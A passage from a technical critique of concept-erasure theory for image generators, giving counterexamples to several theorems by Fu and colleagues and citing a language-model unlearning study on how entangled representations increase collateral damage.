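Fu and colleagues, whose definition of erasure requires zero mutual information $I(C;X)$ between the target's presence in the prompt and the picture, state two trade-offs of their own. According to Theorem 4.4, every erasure method satisfies

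$$\mathcal L_{\text{fid}}+\alpha\,I(C;X)\ge\beta$$

for some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{fid}}$ is the change in pictures for prompts without the target. They offer only a sketch, which argues that a model of limited capacity has to reuse the same weights for different concepts. The find-and-replace model is a counterexample, because its information and its change to other prompts are both zero. So is the version that edits the text encoder's weights. The theorem might hold for some stricter kind of removal, but its definition of erasure doesn't require one.

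According to Theorem 4.8, the damage is at least $f(\mathcal E)$, where $\mathcal E$ is the target's entanglement with other concepts and $f$ is some increasing function. Fu and colleagues define entanglement as the mutual information between $C$ and the pictures for prompts that don't mention the target. If $C$ records whether the prompt names the target, it is always 0 for those prompts, so it carries no information and entanglement is zero for every concept. They also don't specify $f$, which could be negative everywhere, making the theorem trivially true.

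Two further theorems, about combinations of concepts, are false without a further assumption. According to Theorem 4.6, if pictures carry no information about one concept, they still carry none once we know whether a second, independent concept was in the prompt. According to Theorem 4.18, if pictures carry no information about any one of several concepts, they carry none about all of them together. Suppose that "cat" and "painting" each appear in a prompt with probability one half, independently, and that the edited model draws a red cushion if exactly one of the words is there and a blue cushion otherwise. The colour carries no information about either word alone. But anyone who knows whether the prompt had "painting" in it can work out from the colour whether it had "cat", so the picture carries one bit of information about the two words together.

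Fu and colleagues mention one assumption for Theorem 4.6, that the concepts are disentangled. If this means that each concept affects the picture separately, it rules out the cushions, but it isn't safe to assume this of image generators. In 35% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion, an attribute meant for one object also appeared on the other. The red bird also survived the erasure of "bird". Nor do Fu and colleagues' results show a trade-off between erasure and image quality across methods. Their method, SCORE, has both the lowest recognition of the target (0.4%) and the best FID (14.3), compared with 15.2% and 19.3 for ESD. A limit might still exist beyond what any of these methods has reached.

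Experiments on language models give better evidence that shared structure causes damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia and varied how strongly the training separated biology from other subjects. They then made each model forget biology, using the same three methods and the same data. For an equal amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less of their other knowledge with two of the methods, and 1.3 times less with the third. The training may also have changed other properties of the models, but the result suggests that the damage from removing a concept depends partly on how developers trained the model, and that they could reduce it before anyone asks for an erasure.
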